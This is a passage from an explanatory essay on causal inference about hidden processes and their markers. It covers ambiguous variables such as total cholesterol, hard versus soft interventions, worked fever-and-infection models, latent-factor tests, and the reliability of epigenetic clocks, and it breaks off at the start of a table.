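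The protective effect of HDL is an assumption of the example. People with high HDL do have less heart disease, but drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials, and people who inherit gene variants that raise only HDL have not clearly had fewer heart attacks. The effect of changing total cholesterol would be ambiguous even if HDL had no effect. Harm would then be 2 × LDL, so raising the total by 10 would add 20 units of harm if the increase came from LDL and none if it came from HDL.

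A more precise tool can help with fat-handedness but not with ambiguity. An experimenter who raises total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed is just raising HDL. Dong proposes replacing the total with its two parts, at least when their effects differ a lot. If the parts have similar effects, a total may be worth keeping because it is easier to measure.

A randomised trial can hide the ambiguity. In another version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines give each kind of cholesterol two levels, low and high, and call the total "medium" when only one is high. The probability of heart disease is 80% if LDL is the high one and 10% if HDL is. A trial of a drug that produces a medium total by raising HDL would find a risk of 10%, but it would not show that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report either figure alone as the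 effect of a medium total. Researchers could instead report both, estimate how likely each underlying change is, or say that they can't tell.

Whether an action changes "only" one variable also depends on how people define the variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, imagines one drug that changes LDL and another that changes total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL. Suppose the first drug adds 10 to LDL, and the second adds 5 to LDL and 5 to HDL. If the variables are LDL and HDL, the first drug changes one and the second changes both, but if the variables are the total and the difference, the reverse is true. People who prescribe a drug typically don't know in advance which description fits it. Spirtes raises the same concern about personality traits such as extraversion, and about brain regions that researchers define by grouping thousands of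 smaller ones, because either could be a mixture of things with different effects.

### Detecting an ambiguous variable

Some computer programs infer parts of a causal graph from observational data by checking which variables correlate and which correlations disappear once a third variable is known. Spirtes and Scheines ask what happens to these inferences if a variable may be ambiguous. They suppose that researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, without knowing that HDL causes one of those two and LDL causes the other.

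HDL and LDL are independent in the example, so the two further diseases do not correlate with each other, although both correlate with total cholesterol. If total cholesterol were an ordinary cause of both diseases, they would normally correlate. A program that assumes its variables are unambiguous therefore infers that changing total cholesterol has no effect on either disease. This inference is wrong, because raising total cholesterol through HDL increases the probability of the first disease from 20% to 90%.

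The four measured variables have twelve possible effects on one another. If the program assumes that no variable is ambiguous, it reports "no effect" for six of them and "can't tell" for the other six. If it allows for ambiguity, four of the "no effect" results also become "can't tell". It then reports "no effect" only between the two further diseases, in both directions.

The main question can sometimes still be answered when ambiguity is allowed for. In a second example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, regardless of kind. The program can then work out the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, because once someone's total is known, the other diseases provide no further information about their heart.

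The first example fails this check. With the probabilities in the paper, people with a medium total have a 36% risk of heart disease if they have the HDL-related disease and 77% if they do not, because the HDL-related disease suggests that the high component is HDL. A researcher who had never heard of HDL could notice this difference and suspect that the total combined components with different effects, although a hidden common cause could also produce such a pattern. Spirtes and Scheines had no general method for telling from the data when the usual programs are unreliable.

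Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that the programs can also infer effects that do not exist. Given data on only total cholesterol and the two further diseases, a standard program may infer that both diseases raise total cholesterol. They propose looking for the independent sources of variation behind the data, which they call shocks. In the example, one shock changes HDL, and therefore both total cholesterol and the first disease. Another changes LDL, and therefore both total cholesterol and the second disease. Each disease also has its own shock, which represents everything else that affects it.

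Total cholesterol has no shock of its own, because it is the sum of HDL and LDL. If the diseases really raised it, other influences would normally affect it too, and these would appear as a separate shock. Casini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a variable is ill-defined if it has no shock of its own and correlates with two variables that are independent of each other but become dependent once its value is known. Independent component analysis can estimate the shocks if they are not normally distributed.

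The test works only if the measured variables include an effect of each component. If researchers measure the HDL-related disease but nothing that LDL affects, the variation in LDL looks like a shock to total cholesterol alone. Until they measure more variables, they can conclude only that the total may be ill-defined. Random error in the cholesterol measurement would cause a similar problem, since it would change the measured total without changing either disease. The method is therefore more useful for raising the suspicion that a marker is ill-defined than for ruling it out.

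### Fixing a variable and shifting it

Holding a barometer's needle in place fixes its position whatever the pressure. Attaching a small weight to the needle makes it read slightly low, but it still moves with the pressure. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call the first kind of intervention structural and the second parametric. Other authors call them hard and soft.

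Shifting breaks Woodward's first condition, but it's often the only practical option. Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example. Assigning people their entire income at random would be extremely expensive, and unethical if some received too little to live on. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is easier, and their income still depends on their education and background. They also cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can fix a mental state, since a belief that didn't depend on a person's earlier beliefs and experiences would hardly be that person's belief. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* gives an example from biology, where adding a chemical to a cell does not usually set the chemical's target to one specific value.

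A shift can show whether one variable affects another even when a hidden common cause influences both. Suppose half of a population comes from rich families, earns $50,000 a year and has a health score of 70. The other half comes from poor families, earns $20,000 and has a score of 50. Family background explains the whole difference in health, and income has no effect. A coin toss now decides who receives an extra $10,000.

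The extra money made no difference to average health, which is 60 among both recipients and everyone else. If each $10,000 improved health by 2 points, recipients would average 62. A researcher who looks only at recipients could still mistake income for a cause of health. Within that group, people with higher incomes are still healthier, because those from rich families now earn $60,000 and those from poor families $30,000.

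The weaker kind of intervention is therefore enough to test for an effect if chance decides who receives it, it affects the outcome only through the intended variable, and it changes that variable enough to make an effect detectable. Researchers must also compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not. Economists use the same logic when they look for an "instrument", a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause.

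Shifting also has an advantage when researchers don't know which variables cause which. Fixing a variable, unlike shifting it, cuts it off from its usual causes, so the experiment can't be used to identify them. Eberhardt and Scheines calculate that for eight variables with no hidden common causes, one experiment that shifts several variables independently is enough to find the whole causal graph. Researchers who fix variables instead may need up to four experiments. The single experiment generally requires more data, however, because the analysis uses more complicated statistical comparisons.

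Hidden common causes can make it necessary to fix a variable rather than just shift it. Suppose A affects C and C affects B, and researchers want to know whether A also affects B directly. Shifting A changes B either way. Comparing only people with the same value of C may not give the answer, because a hidden common cause of C and B can make A and B correlated among those people even if A has no direct effect. Eberhardt and Scheines found that when every pair of the three variables has a hidden common cause, independence tests cannot distinguish the two possibilities even if researchers shift all three variables. If researchers could fix C, they would only need to change A and see whether B still responded.

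Fixing the marker may also be necessary when the question is what happens without it. A drug that lowers a protein by 20% shows what happens over that range, but the body may function normally with 80% of the protein and badly with none.

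## What changing the marker shows about the hidden process

Suppose doctors cool feverish patients in a way that meets Woodward's conditions, and the patients feel better. The doctors can conclude that a lower temperature improves how patients feel. They can't conclude that cooling weakened the infection, because being hot is unpleasant in itself, and the patients could feel better while the infection is as strong as ever. A larger or more careful study of temperature and symptoms would not settle whether the infection weakened.

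### Two models with the same data

Two invented models prove this. In both, P is the hidden process (the severity of the infection), M is the marker (body temperature) and Y is the readout (a score for how ill the patient feels). Each is expressed as a difference from its average, so its mean is zero. The lowercase letters are noise terms, which stand for everything else that affects a variable. They have a mean of zero and are independent of each other and of the first variable in the chain.

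In Model A, the infection raises the temperature, and the temperature makes patients feel ill (P → M → Y). P has a variance of 1, and

M = P + e, where e has a variance of 1

Y = 0.5M + u, where u has a variance of 1

In Model B, the temperature affects the infection, and the infection makes patients feel ill (M → P → Y). M has a variance of 2, and

P = 0.5M + v, where v has a variance of 0.5

Y = P + w, where w has a variance of 0.5

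The variances of independent terms add, and halving a variable divides its variance by four. In Model A, M therefore has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and Y has variance 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In Model B, P has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, so Y has variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The covariance of M and Y is again 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Suppose doctors set the temperature M to m. In Model A, setting M deletes the equation M = P + e and leaves Y = 0.5m + u. In Model B, doing so replaces the natural variation in M, so P = 0.5m + v and Y = 0.5m + v + w.

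| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of M | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Covariance of M and Y | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of Y under do(M = m) | 0.5m | 0.5m |
| Variance of Y under do(M = m) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of P under do(M = m) | 0 | 0.5m |

If doctors lower the temperature by 2 units, the symptom score falls by 1 unit on average in both models. The infection also weakens by 1 unit in Model B, but it does not change in Model A. If all the variables are normally distributed, temperature and symptom score have the same joint distribution in both models, so no analysis of these two variables could tell the models apart. Changing the symptoms directly would not help either, because symptoms do not affect temperature in either model.

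This is an instance of a general theorem. In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) ask which causal graphs remain indistinguishable when some variables are unmeasured. We can remove an unmeasured variable between two measured ones if we draw arrows directly from its causes to its effects. Removing P from Model B leaves M → Y. In Model A, P directly affects only one measured variable, so removing it also leaves M → Y. Graphs that reduce to the same form stay indistinguishable even if experimenters can record the natural value of every measured variable and then set it to any value. The doctors therefore need to measure something else, because better control over the temperature would not help them.

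### Adding a second readout

Let Z be a second readout that depends on the infection, such as a count of bacteria in the blood:

Z = P + n, where n is independent noise with a variance of 0.5

Under do(M = m), Z and P have the same mean, which is 0 in Model A and 0.5m in Model B. If doctors cool patients by 2 units, the average bacterial count stays the same in Model A and falls by 1 unit in Model B.

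The second readout can help distinguish the two models even before anyone cools a patient. In Model A, the infection affects symptoms only through temperature, so among patients with the same temperature, those with more bacteria feel no worse. In Model B, a more severe infection means both more bacteria and worse symptoms, even among patients with the same temperature. The correlation between Z and Y among these patients is 0 in Model A and 0.5 in Model B.

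Finding that correlation would rule out Model A but not establish Model B. Suppose the infection causes both the fever and the symptoms, and the fever affects neither the infection nor the symptoms, just as air pressure causes both barometer readings and storms. With M = P + e and Y = P + w, this third model would produce the same observations as Model B, even if we could observe P. Cooling patients would distinguish the two models, because the symptoms would improve in Model B and stay the same in the third model.

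The more direct way to find out whether cooling affects the infection is to measure whether Z changes when doctors set the temperature. Observing all three variables and then recording only how Y responds to cooling is not quite enough. Dehydration, for instance, might make patients feel worse and also concentrate the bacteria in their blood. Z and Y would then correlate among patients with the same temperature, even if cooling improved the symptoms without affecting the infection.

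That evidence depends on the assumption that M can affect Z only through P. A patient's pulse would be a bad second readout because heat speeds up the heart in healthy people too, so cooling would slow the pulse whether or not it weakened the infection. Boge's *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide* quotes a warning by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen about this kind of error, in which an intervention affects a detector other than through the thing the detector is meant to detect.

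The measured variables alone cannot confirm the assumption. Adding Z to Model B and leaving out P gives a graph with arrows from M to both readouts and a hidden common cause of the readouts. By the theorem of Ansanelli and colleagues, every experiment on M, Y and Z could therefore give the same results if temperature acted directly on both readouts.

Support has to come from outside those experiments. Researchers can change the marker where the process is absent, for example by warming healthy volunteers, and check that the readout does not respond. If the marker is a blood protein, they can add it to a sample in a test tube to see whether it interferes with the laboratory test. They can also use some other means to keep the process from changing while they change the marker. If Z still responds, it is responding by a route that bypasses the process. It also helps to know how the readout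 works. For example, a laboratory that grows bacteria from every blood sample at the same temperature has removed one way for the patient's temperature to affect the count. Further readouts with different weaknesses make a shared error less likely (see "When several markers agree").

The researchers must also check that Z responds to P at all, for example by confirming that an effective antibiotic lowers the bacterial count.

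### What each result rules out

When Y is the only readout, an experiment on the marker has four possible results. The table applies if the intervention was clean and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect big enough to matter.

| Marker M | Readout Y | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Changes | That M has no effect on Y | Whether the effect went through P, and whether M's usual level has any effect |
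| Raised | Does not change | That extra M changes Y under these conditions | Whether M was already having its full effect, whether something offset the change, and whether P changed without affecting Y |
| Lowered | Changes | That Y is the same with or without the M that was removed | Whether the effect went through P, and whether raising M above its usual level would do anything |
| Lowered | Does not change | That Y depends on the M that was removed under these conditions | Whether another cause took over, whether the remaining M was enough, and whether P changed without affecting Y |

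Even if changing the marker changes Y, the marker may still be a by-product of the process. In Model A, the fever is a by-product of the infection, yet cooling improves the symptoms. If a suitable second readout, Z, also changes, the process probably changed. If Z is known to be sensitive to P but stays the same, the effect on Y probably did not go through P.

Raising a marker can lead to a different conclusion than lowering it. People who get no vitamin C develop scurvy, but extra vitamin C does little for someone who already has enough. An experiment that only gave extra vitamin C to well-fed people could therefore miss an effect that depriving them of it would reveal.

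### Why a marker that matters may appear not to

The vitamin example is a case of saturation, in which a cause has already had its full effect. Saturation can also hide the effect of lowering a marker, if people normally have more of it than the process needs. Testing several levels of the marker, including very low ones, can reveal this.

Redundancy means that another cause can produce the same effect. In the comments on the forum post *When Observation Beats Experiment*, its author describes imaginary rats that turn purple if either of two chemicals is abundant. In a rat with plenty of the second chemical, raising or lowering the first doesn't change the colour. Removing both would reveal that each can produce it. More generally, some effects appear only when experimenters set two variables at once. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) constructs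 two models of three measured variables that give identical probabilities under observation and in every experiment that sets a single variable, although one model has an arrow that the other lacks. Setting two variables together reveals the arrow. Eberhardt also gives a variant in which no experiment on the measured variables can reveal it.

Compensation occurs when another change offsets the effect of the intervention. Boge describes an experiment at the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne plant, where researchers dimmed the lights step by step to see how lighting affected productivity. Productivity began to fall only when the light was about as dim as moonlight. A later analysis suggested that the attention researchers gave the workers, to secure their cooperation, had raised their motivation enough to make up for the poor light.

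The productivity figures would look much the same if the workers didn't need much light (saturation). Giving a second group the same attention under unchanged lighting could help distinguish the two explanations. If the attention raised motivation, that group's output should go up.

Compensation is a particular concern in living things, because bodies regulate temperature, blood sugar and much else. Many methods of causal inference assume that a cause correlates with its effect, which excludes cases where two influences cancel exactly. Such cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence if the influences were unrelated, but it is less surprising in a system that keeps some quantity constant.

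Timing can also hide an effect. If a doctor lowers a patient's blood glucose and measures haemoglobin A1c two days later, the result will hardly have changed, because A1c reflects glucose over several weeks. The opposite mistake is to find an effect and stop measuring too soon. According to Boge, trials of caffeine have found harmful changes such as higher blood pressure, while observational studies associate coffee with benefits such as a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. The trials lasted only weeks or months, so they could not show what a lifetime of coffee does. The observational studies may reflect other differences between people who drink coffee and those who don't.

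### "Can change the process" and "does so normally"

A successful experiment on a marker can also mislead. The main example in *When Observation Beats Experiment* is a strain of purple laboratory rats. Researchers suspect that a chemical called X causes the colour. When they stop purple rats from producing X, the colour disappears, and when they make ordinary rats produce more of it, those rats turn purple. The misleading conclusion, which seems obvious, is that the strain is purple because it has a lot of X.

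But suppose the rats make the pigment by combining X with a second chemical, so that more of either one means more pigment. On a logarithmic scale, the amounts of the two chemicals add up, and in this example with invented numbers, a rat is purple if the total is above 10.

| Rats | X | Second chemical | Total | Purple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Purple strain, if X is high | 7 | 4 | 11 | Yes |
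| Purple strain, if the second chemical is high | 4 | 7 | 11 | Yes |

Lowering X by 3 removes the colour in either version of the purple strain, and raising X by 3 turns ordinary rats purple. Both experiments therefore give the same results even if the purple rats have no more X than other rats. To find out why the strain is purple, researchers have to measure X in unaltered rats. They still need experiments to discover that the pigment depends on two chemicals.

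The post's author had ageing research in mind. The textbook *The Biology of Aging* repeatedly describes the gold standard of evidence as showing that adding a substance speeds up ageing and removing it slows ageing down. The author objects that many such manipulations change how long animals live, even though it isn't clear that the substance changes much as animals normally age.

Suppose that halving a protein in mice extends their lives by 20%, but the protein rises by only 2% between youth and old age. If the effect is proportional, a 2% difference in the protein changes lifespan by less than 1%. A drug that lowers the protein might be valuable, but the protein's rise with age explains very little of why old mice are frail.

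A protein could cause damage that builds up over a lifetime even if its level stays constant. The post therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that measuring whether a substance changes with age would show whether it is relevant. Such measurements can rule out an increase in the protein as the difference between old and young mice, but they cannot show that its constant level is harmless.

If a marker rises as a process develops, a more specific experiment is to prevent only that rise. For example, in a study of ageing, researchers would keep the marker at its youthful level in animals and change nothing else. If the animals then aged more slowly, this would show that the natural rise contributes to their ageing. Raising the marker to ten times its normal level would not show this, because the body may never produce that much of it.

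### Experiment and observation

Philosophers disagree about how much of an experiment's value comes from changing something. Currie and Levy, in *Why Experiments Matter*, defend the traditional view that experiments are an especially powerful way to test hypotheses, because experimenters can isolate an object, change one of its properties and repeat the procedure with small variations. Isaac Newton, for example, split a beam of sunlight with one prism and sent part of the spectrum through another. He turned the first prism to compare how much the second bent different parts of the spectrum. Currie and Levy accept that similar tests sometimes occur naturally, but they think there are rarely enough of them, whereas experimenters can create their own.

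In *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, Boyd and Matthiessen argue that physically manipulating an object gives no general advantage in itself. They count one method as better than another if it reliably distinguishes between more of the hypotheses in question. People usually claim that experiments are better "all else being equal", so Boyd and Matthiessen ask what "all else" includes. If two methods produce equally precise, plentiful and relevant data over the same range of conditions, it isn't obvious why the one that involved manipulation should distinguish between more hypotheses.

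Boyd and Matthiessen attribute the success of good experiments to features that observations can share: a clear signal, an understanding of what else contributes to the data, and enough variation in the conditions that produce the signal to allow comparison. Physicists who study neutrinos, for example, can get many more of them from a nuclear reactor than from a distant exploding star, but a reactor also produces a lot of noise. Which source is better depends on the signal they are looking for, not on human control over the reactor. Boyd and Matthiessen also doubt that useful natural events are generally rare, since cosmic rays arrive faster than people could readily produce them.

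Fixing a variable can destroy information, because it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Boyd and Matthiessen cite a formal example by Spirtes and colleagues in which two causal structures can be distinguished by observation but not by intervening on one of the variables.

Mikhalevich reaches a similar conclusion in *Intervention and Experiment*, using John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. Snow compared households with different water supplies and found more cholera in those with contaminated water. A household's supply did not depend on things like social class, so the groups were already comparable. Mikhalevich argues that the results would have been the same if Snow had assigned the water supplies himself.

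On this view, intervention mainly saves time. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played baboons a sequence of recorded calls in which a high-ranking animal seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one. The baboons looked towards the sound for longer than when the calls fitted the hierarchy, which suggests they knew who ranked above whom. Real reversals like this would have provided the same evidence, but the researchers might have waited years to see enough of them.

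The best reply is that researchers need to know less beforehand if they randomise. Snow's comparison was convincing because he could argue that water supply was unrelated to other causes of cholera. Boyd and Matthiessen make a similar point about astronomers who compared active galaxies with inactive ones of similar shape and brightness. In both cases the researchers had to know which other differences might matter. Assigning groups by coin toss makes them comparable on average, even in respects that nobody has thought of. Boyd and Matthiessen accept this advantage and say that randomisation is most useful where knowledge of other causes is weakest. Researchers studying a hidden process often lack such knowledge, because they are unlikely to have a complete list of what affects a process they cannot observe.

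There is also a mathematical reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about what causes what, the probabilities of what people observe never determine the results of all possible interventions. For example, Model B and the barometer-like model of fever predict the same observations but different results when someone cools the patients. A natural event can do the cooling just as well as a doctor, as Boyd and Matthiessen could answer, but someone then has to show that the event was unrelated to the other causes of the symptoms. A doctor who tosses a coin to decide whom to cool doesn't have to show this, because the coin toss is unrelated to those causes.

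Experiments need assumptions too, so Eberhardt rejects the idea that randomised trials are a gold standard that can stand alone. If every effect is linear, for example, experiments that set one variable at a time are enough to find all the arrows between the measured variables, even when there are hidden common causes. Without an assumption of that kind, researchers may need many experiments that each set several variables. Assuming linearity does not help with the fever, because Models A and B are both linear and the disputed arrow runs to an unmeasured variable. Choosing at random who gets cooled does not help either, because it protects against unknown common causes of temperature and symptoms, and neither model has one.

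## When several markers agree

Doctors who cool a feverish patient need a second marker to tell whether the infection has weakened. Extra markers are also useful when nobody intervenes. If three markers of one process correlate, researchers can estimate how closely each follows the process without observing the process itself. The estimate depends on an assumption about why the markers correlate, which is easy to get wrong.

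### The one-factor model

A latent variable is an unmeasured quantity that a statistical model posits to explain why several measurements correlate. The simplest such model has one latent variable, written η (eta), and describes each marker as a multiple of η plus an error:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Xᵢ is marker number i, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its loading, λᵢ, is how much it rises when η rises by one unit. The error, εᵢ, is everything else that affects the marker. Since nobody can observe η, its unit is arbitrary, and researchers usually set Var(η) = 1. The model assumes the errors are independent of η and of each other.

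Two markers then correlate only because both depend on η, so the errors drop out of their covariance:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = λ₁λ₂Var(η) = λ₁λ₂

The same holds for every other pair. With three markers, multiplying two of the covariances and dividing by the third leaves a single loading:

Cov(X₁, X₂) × Cov(X₁, X₃) / Cov(X₂, X₃) = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁²

Suppose η is the severity of an infection, and the markers are body temperature (X₁), the bacterial count (X₂) and the white blood cell count (X₃). In invented data, each marker has a variance of 1, and the covariance is 0.48 for temperature and bacteria, 0.40 for temperature and white cells, and 0.30 for bacteria and white cells. Then λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading of temperature is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.6 for bacteria and 0.5 for white cells. Severity therefore accounts for 64% of the variation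 in temperature, 36% in bacteria and 25% in white cells.

One marker is not enough for this calculation, because its variance could come from η and error in any proportion. Two markers provide one covariance, which fixes only the product of their loadings. A product of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, or from 0.5 and 0.96. A third marker adds one unknown loading but two covariances, so there are three equations for three unknown loadings.

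Because three loadings can usually reproduce three covariances exactly, a perfect fit with three markers is no evidence for the model. A fourth marker provides a real check. There are now six covariances and only four loadings, and the model requires that

Cov(X₁, X₂) × Cov(X₃, X₄) = Cov(X₁, X₃) × Cov(X₂, X₄) = Cov(X₁, X₄) × Cov(X₂, X₃)

If the fourth marker has a loading of 0.7, all three products equal 0.168. If the products differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong.

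### Why a good fit does not establish a single cause

Even when many markers fit the model, η is only whatever the markers have in common. Calling it "severity of infection" is an interpretation. For example, if researchers measured several proteins in the same blood samples, η might partly reflect how concentrated each person's blood was.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The basic claim is that the equation describes the correlations among the markers. The structural claim adds that other things affect the markers only through η, and that the markers affect nothing else. A good fit supports the basic claim but does not test the structural one. If a high temperature makes patients feel ill, as in Model A, the structural claim is false even if the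 three infection markers fit the equation perfectly.

A single factor can also come from several causes that influence each other. Suppose bad sleep makes people anxious and anxiety makes them sleep badly. People who have had one problem for long enough will tend to have the other too, so a questionnaire that covers both may appear to measure one thing. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) shows that we cannot distinguish one underlying factor from two causally related ones using data collected on a single occasion.

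In other cases, the indicators make up the variable instead of resulting from it. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, discusses an index of social integration that adds up scores for close friends, marriage, community groups and attendance at religious services. Among 76,362 nurses, those in the top quarter of the index had a 21% lower rate of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. But when researchers examined the components separately, only attending services more than once a week was clearly associated with less heart disease. Raising someone's score by introducing them to new friends might therefore not lower their risk. Like total cholesterol, the index is ambiguous because the effect of raising it may depend on which component changes.

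### The proportionality test

The structural claim can be tested even though η is unobserved. If a treatment reaches the markers only through η, its effect on each marker must be proportional to that marker's loading. For a randomised treatment T, this means that for any two markers i and j

[E(Xᵢ | T = 1) − E(Xᵢ | T = 0)] / λᵢ = [E(Xⱼ | T = 1) − E(Xⱼ | T = 0)] / λⱼ

where E means the average, T = 1 means treated and T = 0 means untreated. In the infection example, suppose an antibiotic lowers severity by one unit, while a cool bath lowers only the temperature.

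| Marker | Loading | Effect of antibiotic | Effect ÷ loading | Effect of bath | Effect ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Bacteria | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| White cells | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who measured only temperature could not tell the two treatments apart. With three markers, the antibiotic passes the test but the bath fails, because the bath changed the temperature without acting through severity.

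VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that the rule applies to any other variable, not just a treatment. For example, if the structural claim is true, the differences in the markers between people who later die and people who survive must also be proportional to the markers' loadings. This holds even if something else affects both η and the risk of death, so researchers can use the test without identifying every common cause.

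The test was applied to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. Psychologists consider it a very good scale, partly because a single factor explains much of the variation in people's answers. In an earlier study of about 13,000 older Americans, people in the top third of the scale were 26% less likely to die over four years than people in the bottom third. Four of the items gave similar results on their own, with risks 15% to 28% lower. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had almost no association with death.

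With data on 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural claim. If the claim were true, a mismatch that large would occur by chance about once in 90 billion samples. This version assumes that the errors in the five items are independent. A second version avoids the assumption by comparing at least three groups of people. If the claim is true, the differences among the groups must follow the same pattern for every item, apart from a scale factor. The second version also rejected the claim overwhelmingly, using four groups defined by survival and earlier exercise.

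A sample of 12,000 can reveal departures too small to matter, but an item with virtually no association with death is not a small departure. The result means that no single quantity called life satisfaction accounts for how all five answers relate to survival. The questionnaire may still be useful to someone who cares about all five aspects of satisfaction.

Passing the test for many different treatments and outcomes would be good evidence for the structural claim, but not proof, because the treatments might be acting on something the markers share other than the process of interest.

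### Independent and shared errors

In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a positive marker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raised the probability of a process from 10% to 50%. If a second marker is just as accurate and its errors are independent, a second positive result raises the probability to 90%. But if the second marker is positive whenever the first one is, the probability stays at 50%. If the second marker is positive in 90% of the people whom the first correctly identifies as having the process, and in half of those it wrongly identifies, the likelihood ratio for the second result is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the probability rises only to 64%.

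Agreement between markers is strong evidence when their errors would have different causes. Keyser and Sarry, in *Robust Biomarkers*, take this idea from Woodward, who observed that instruments with different designs and physical principles are unlikely to have exactly the same errors. They add that biomarkers can share bodily pathways and still respond differently to a treatment. They suggest checking independence by intervening at some distance from the markers and recording when the markers diverge as well as when they agree. Divergence can help eliminate a theory about how a process works.

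Shared errors also distort the estimated loadings. Suppose dehydration concentrates the blood, which raises both the bacterial count and the white cell count and increases their covariance from 0.30 to 0.45. The formula now gives loadings of 0.65 for temperature, 0.73 for bacteria and 0.61 for white cells. Temperature is still the best of the three markers, with a true loading of 0.8, but it appears worse than the bacterial count because temperature doesn't share the error.

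A randomised treatment can reveal correlated errors. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) shows that researchers can estimate the ratio of two loadings either from a third marker or from the effects of a treatment. In this example, using white cells as the third marker gives a bacteria-to-temperature ratio of 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13. The antibiotic's effects give 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which is correct as long as the antibiotic doesn't affect dehydration. A disagreement this large suggests that the errors may be correlated.

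Sometimes the most useful extra measurement is of a different kind. The forum post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* gives an example from its author's work testing changes to a company's sign-up pages. Some changes increased sign-ups, apparently because users preferred the new content or order. Server logs later showed that loading delays had a much larger effect, and that some successful changes had only hidden a delay. Several measures of sign-ups could have agreed perfectly without revealing this. One commenter objected that measuring more things also produces more chance correlations, which is a serious problem in research on epigenetic clocks.

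### How an epigenetic clock works

Cells attach small chemical groups called methyl groups to DNA at places known as CpG sites. This process, DNA methylation, affects gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. The human genome has about 28 million CpG sites, and methylation changes with age at an estimated third of them, according to Arpawong, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)*. An epigenetic clock is a formula that converts methylation at selected sites into an age or a rate of ageing.

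Arpawong and colleagues built their own clock using blood samples from 3,177 older Americans and methylation levels at 697,684 sites. They trained it on half of the people and tested it on the other half. For each of eight health measures, including C-reactive protein and lung function, they fitted a weighted sum of methylation levels to predict the measure. They penalised large weights, which removed most sites and left between 60 and 516 for each measure. They then added up the eight predictions and rescaled the total to have the same average and spread as people's ages, which is the only reason the result is in years.

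Other clocks have different targets:

| Clock | What researchers trained it to predict | CpG sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum | Chronological age | 71 |
| Horvath multi-tissue | Chronological age | 353 |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, through clinical measurements | 513 |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, through estimated blood proteins and smoking | 1,030 |
| DunedinPACE | Pace of ageing | 173 |

Biological age is supposed to be how far a person's body has aged, not the time since birth. Researchers usually compare a person's clock result with the average for people of the same age. A 50-year-old whose result is typical of 55-year-olds counts as biologically five years older.

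This is a problem for clocks trained on chronological age, because a perfect one would give everybody their actual age and so couldn't show who was ageing faster. The review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* reports that the Horvath clock already has a correlation of 0.96 with chronological age. Training on the risk of death avoids this problem, but then "biological age" means something closer to poor health. Nobody can observe biological age directly, so there is no standard for calibrating the clocks or settling which target is right.

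### Testing one result with twelve clocks

Researchers have begun using clocks to judge treatments, because waiting for people to die takes decades. A typical study calculates a clock before and after a diet or supplement and reports that participants became biologically younger. Researchers can choose among many clocks. If twelve clocks were independent and a treatment had no effect, the chance of at least one changing significantly at the usual 5% threshold would be 46%. Real clocks are correlated, which lowers that chance, but researchers can still pick a favourable result.

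In *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three studies in which one clock had fallen significantly. The treatments were a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise, two years of folic acid and vitamin B12, and an eight-week programme of diet, exercise and supplements. They calculated 11 other clocks for each study, and none fell significantly. In the vitamin study, ten of the 11 rose. In the eight-week study, even the original result was no longer significant when they recalculated it.

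These studies had only 14 to 30 participants, so a real effect could have gone undetected in many of the clocks. Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for the opposite movement in the vitamin study. Borrus and colleagues describe a clock's result as a mixture of a signal shared with other clocks, a component specific to that clock, and technical noise. When only one clock changes, the pattern alone cannot show whether the change is noise or a real effect on that clock's specific component.

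To find out what a real change looks like, the researchers examined three events that should make people biologically older: major surgery, radiotherapy with or without chemotherapy, and COVID-19 infection. At least four of the 12 clocks rose significantly in each case. The researchers then looked for treatments that produced the same pattern in reverse, and found it in two versions of a Mediterranean diet and a three-week alcohol treatment programme. Each type of clock could have changed 18 times across the three harmful events and 18 times across the three treatments.

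| Type of clock | Significant rises after harmful events | Significant falls after treatments |
|---|---|---|
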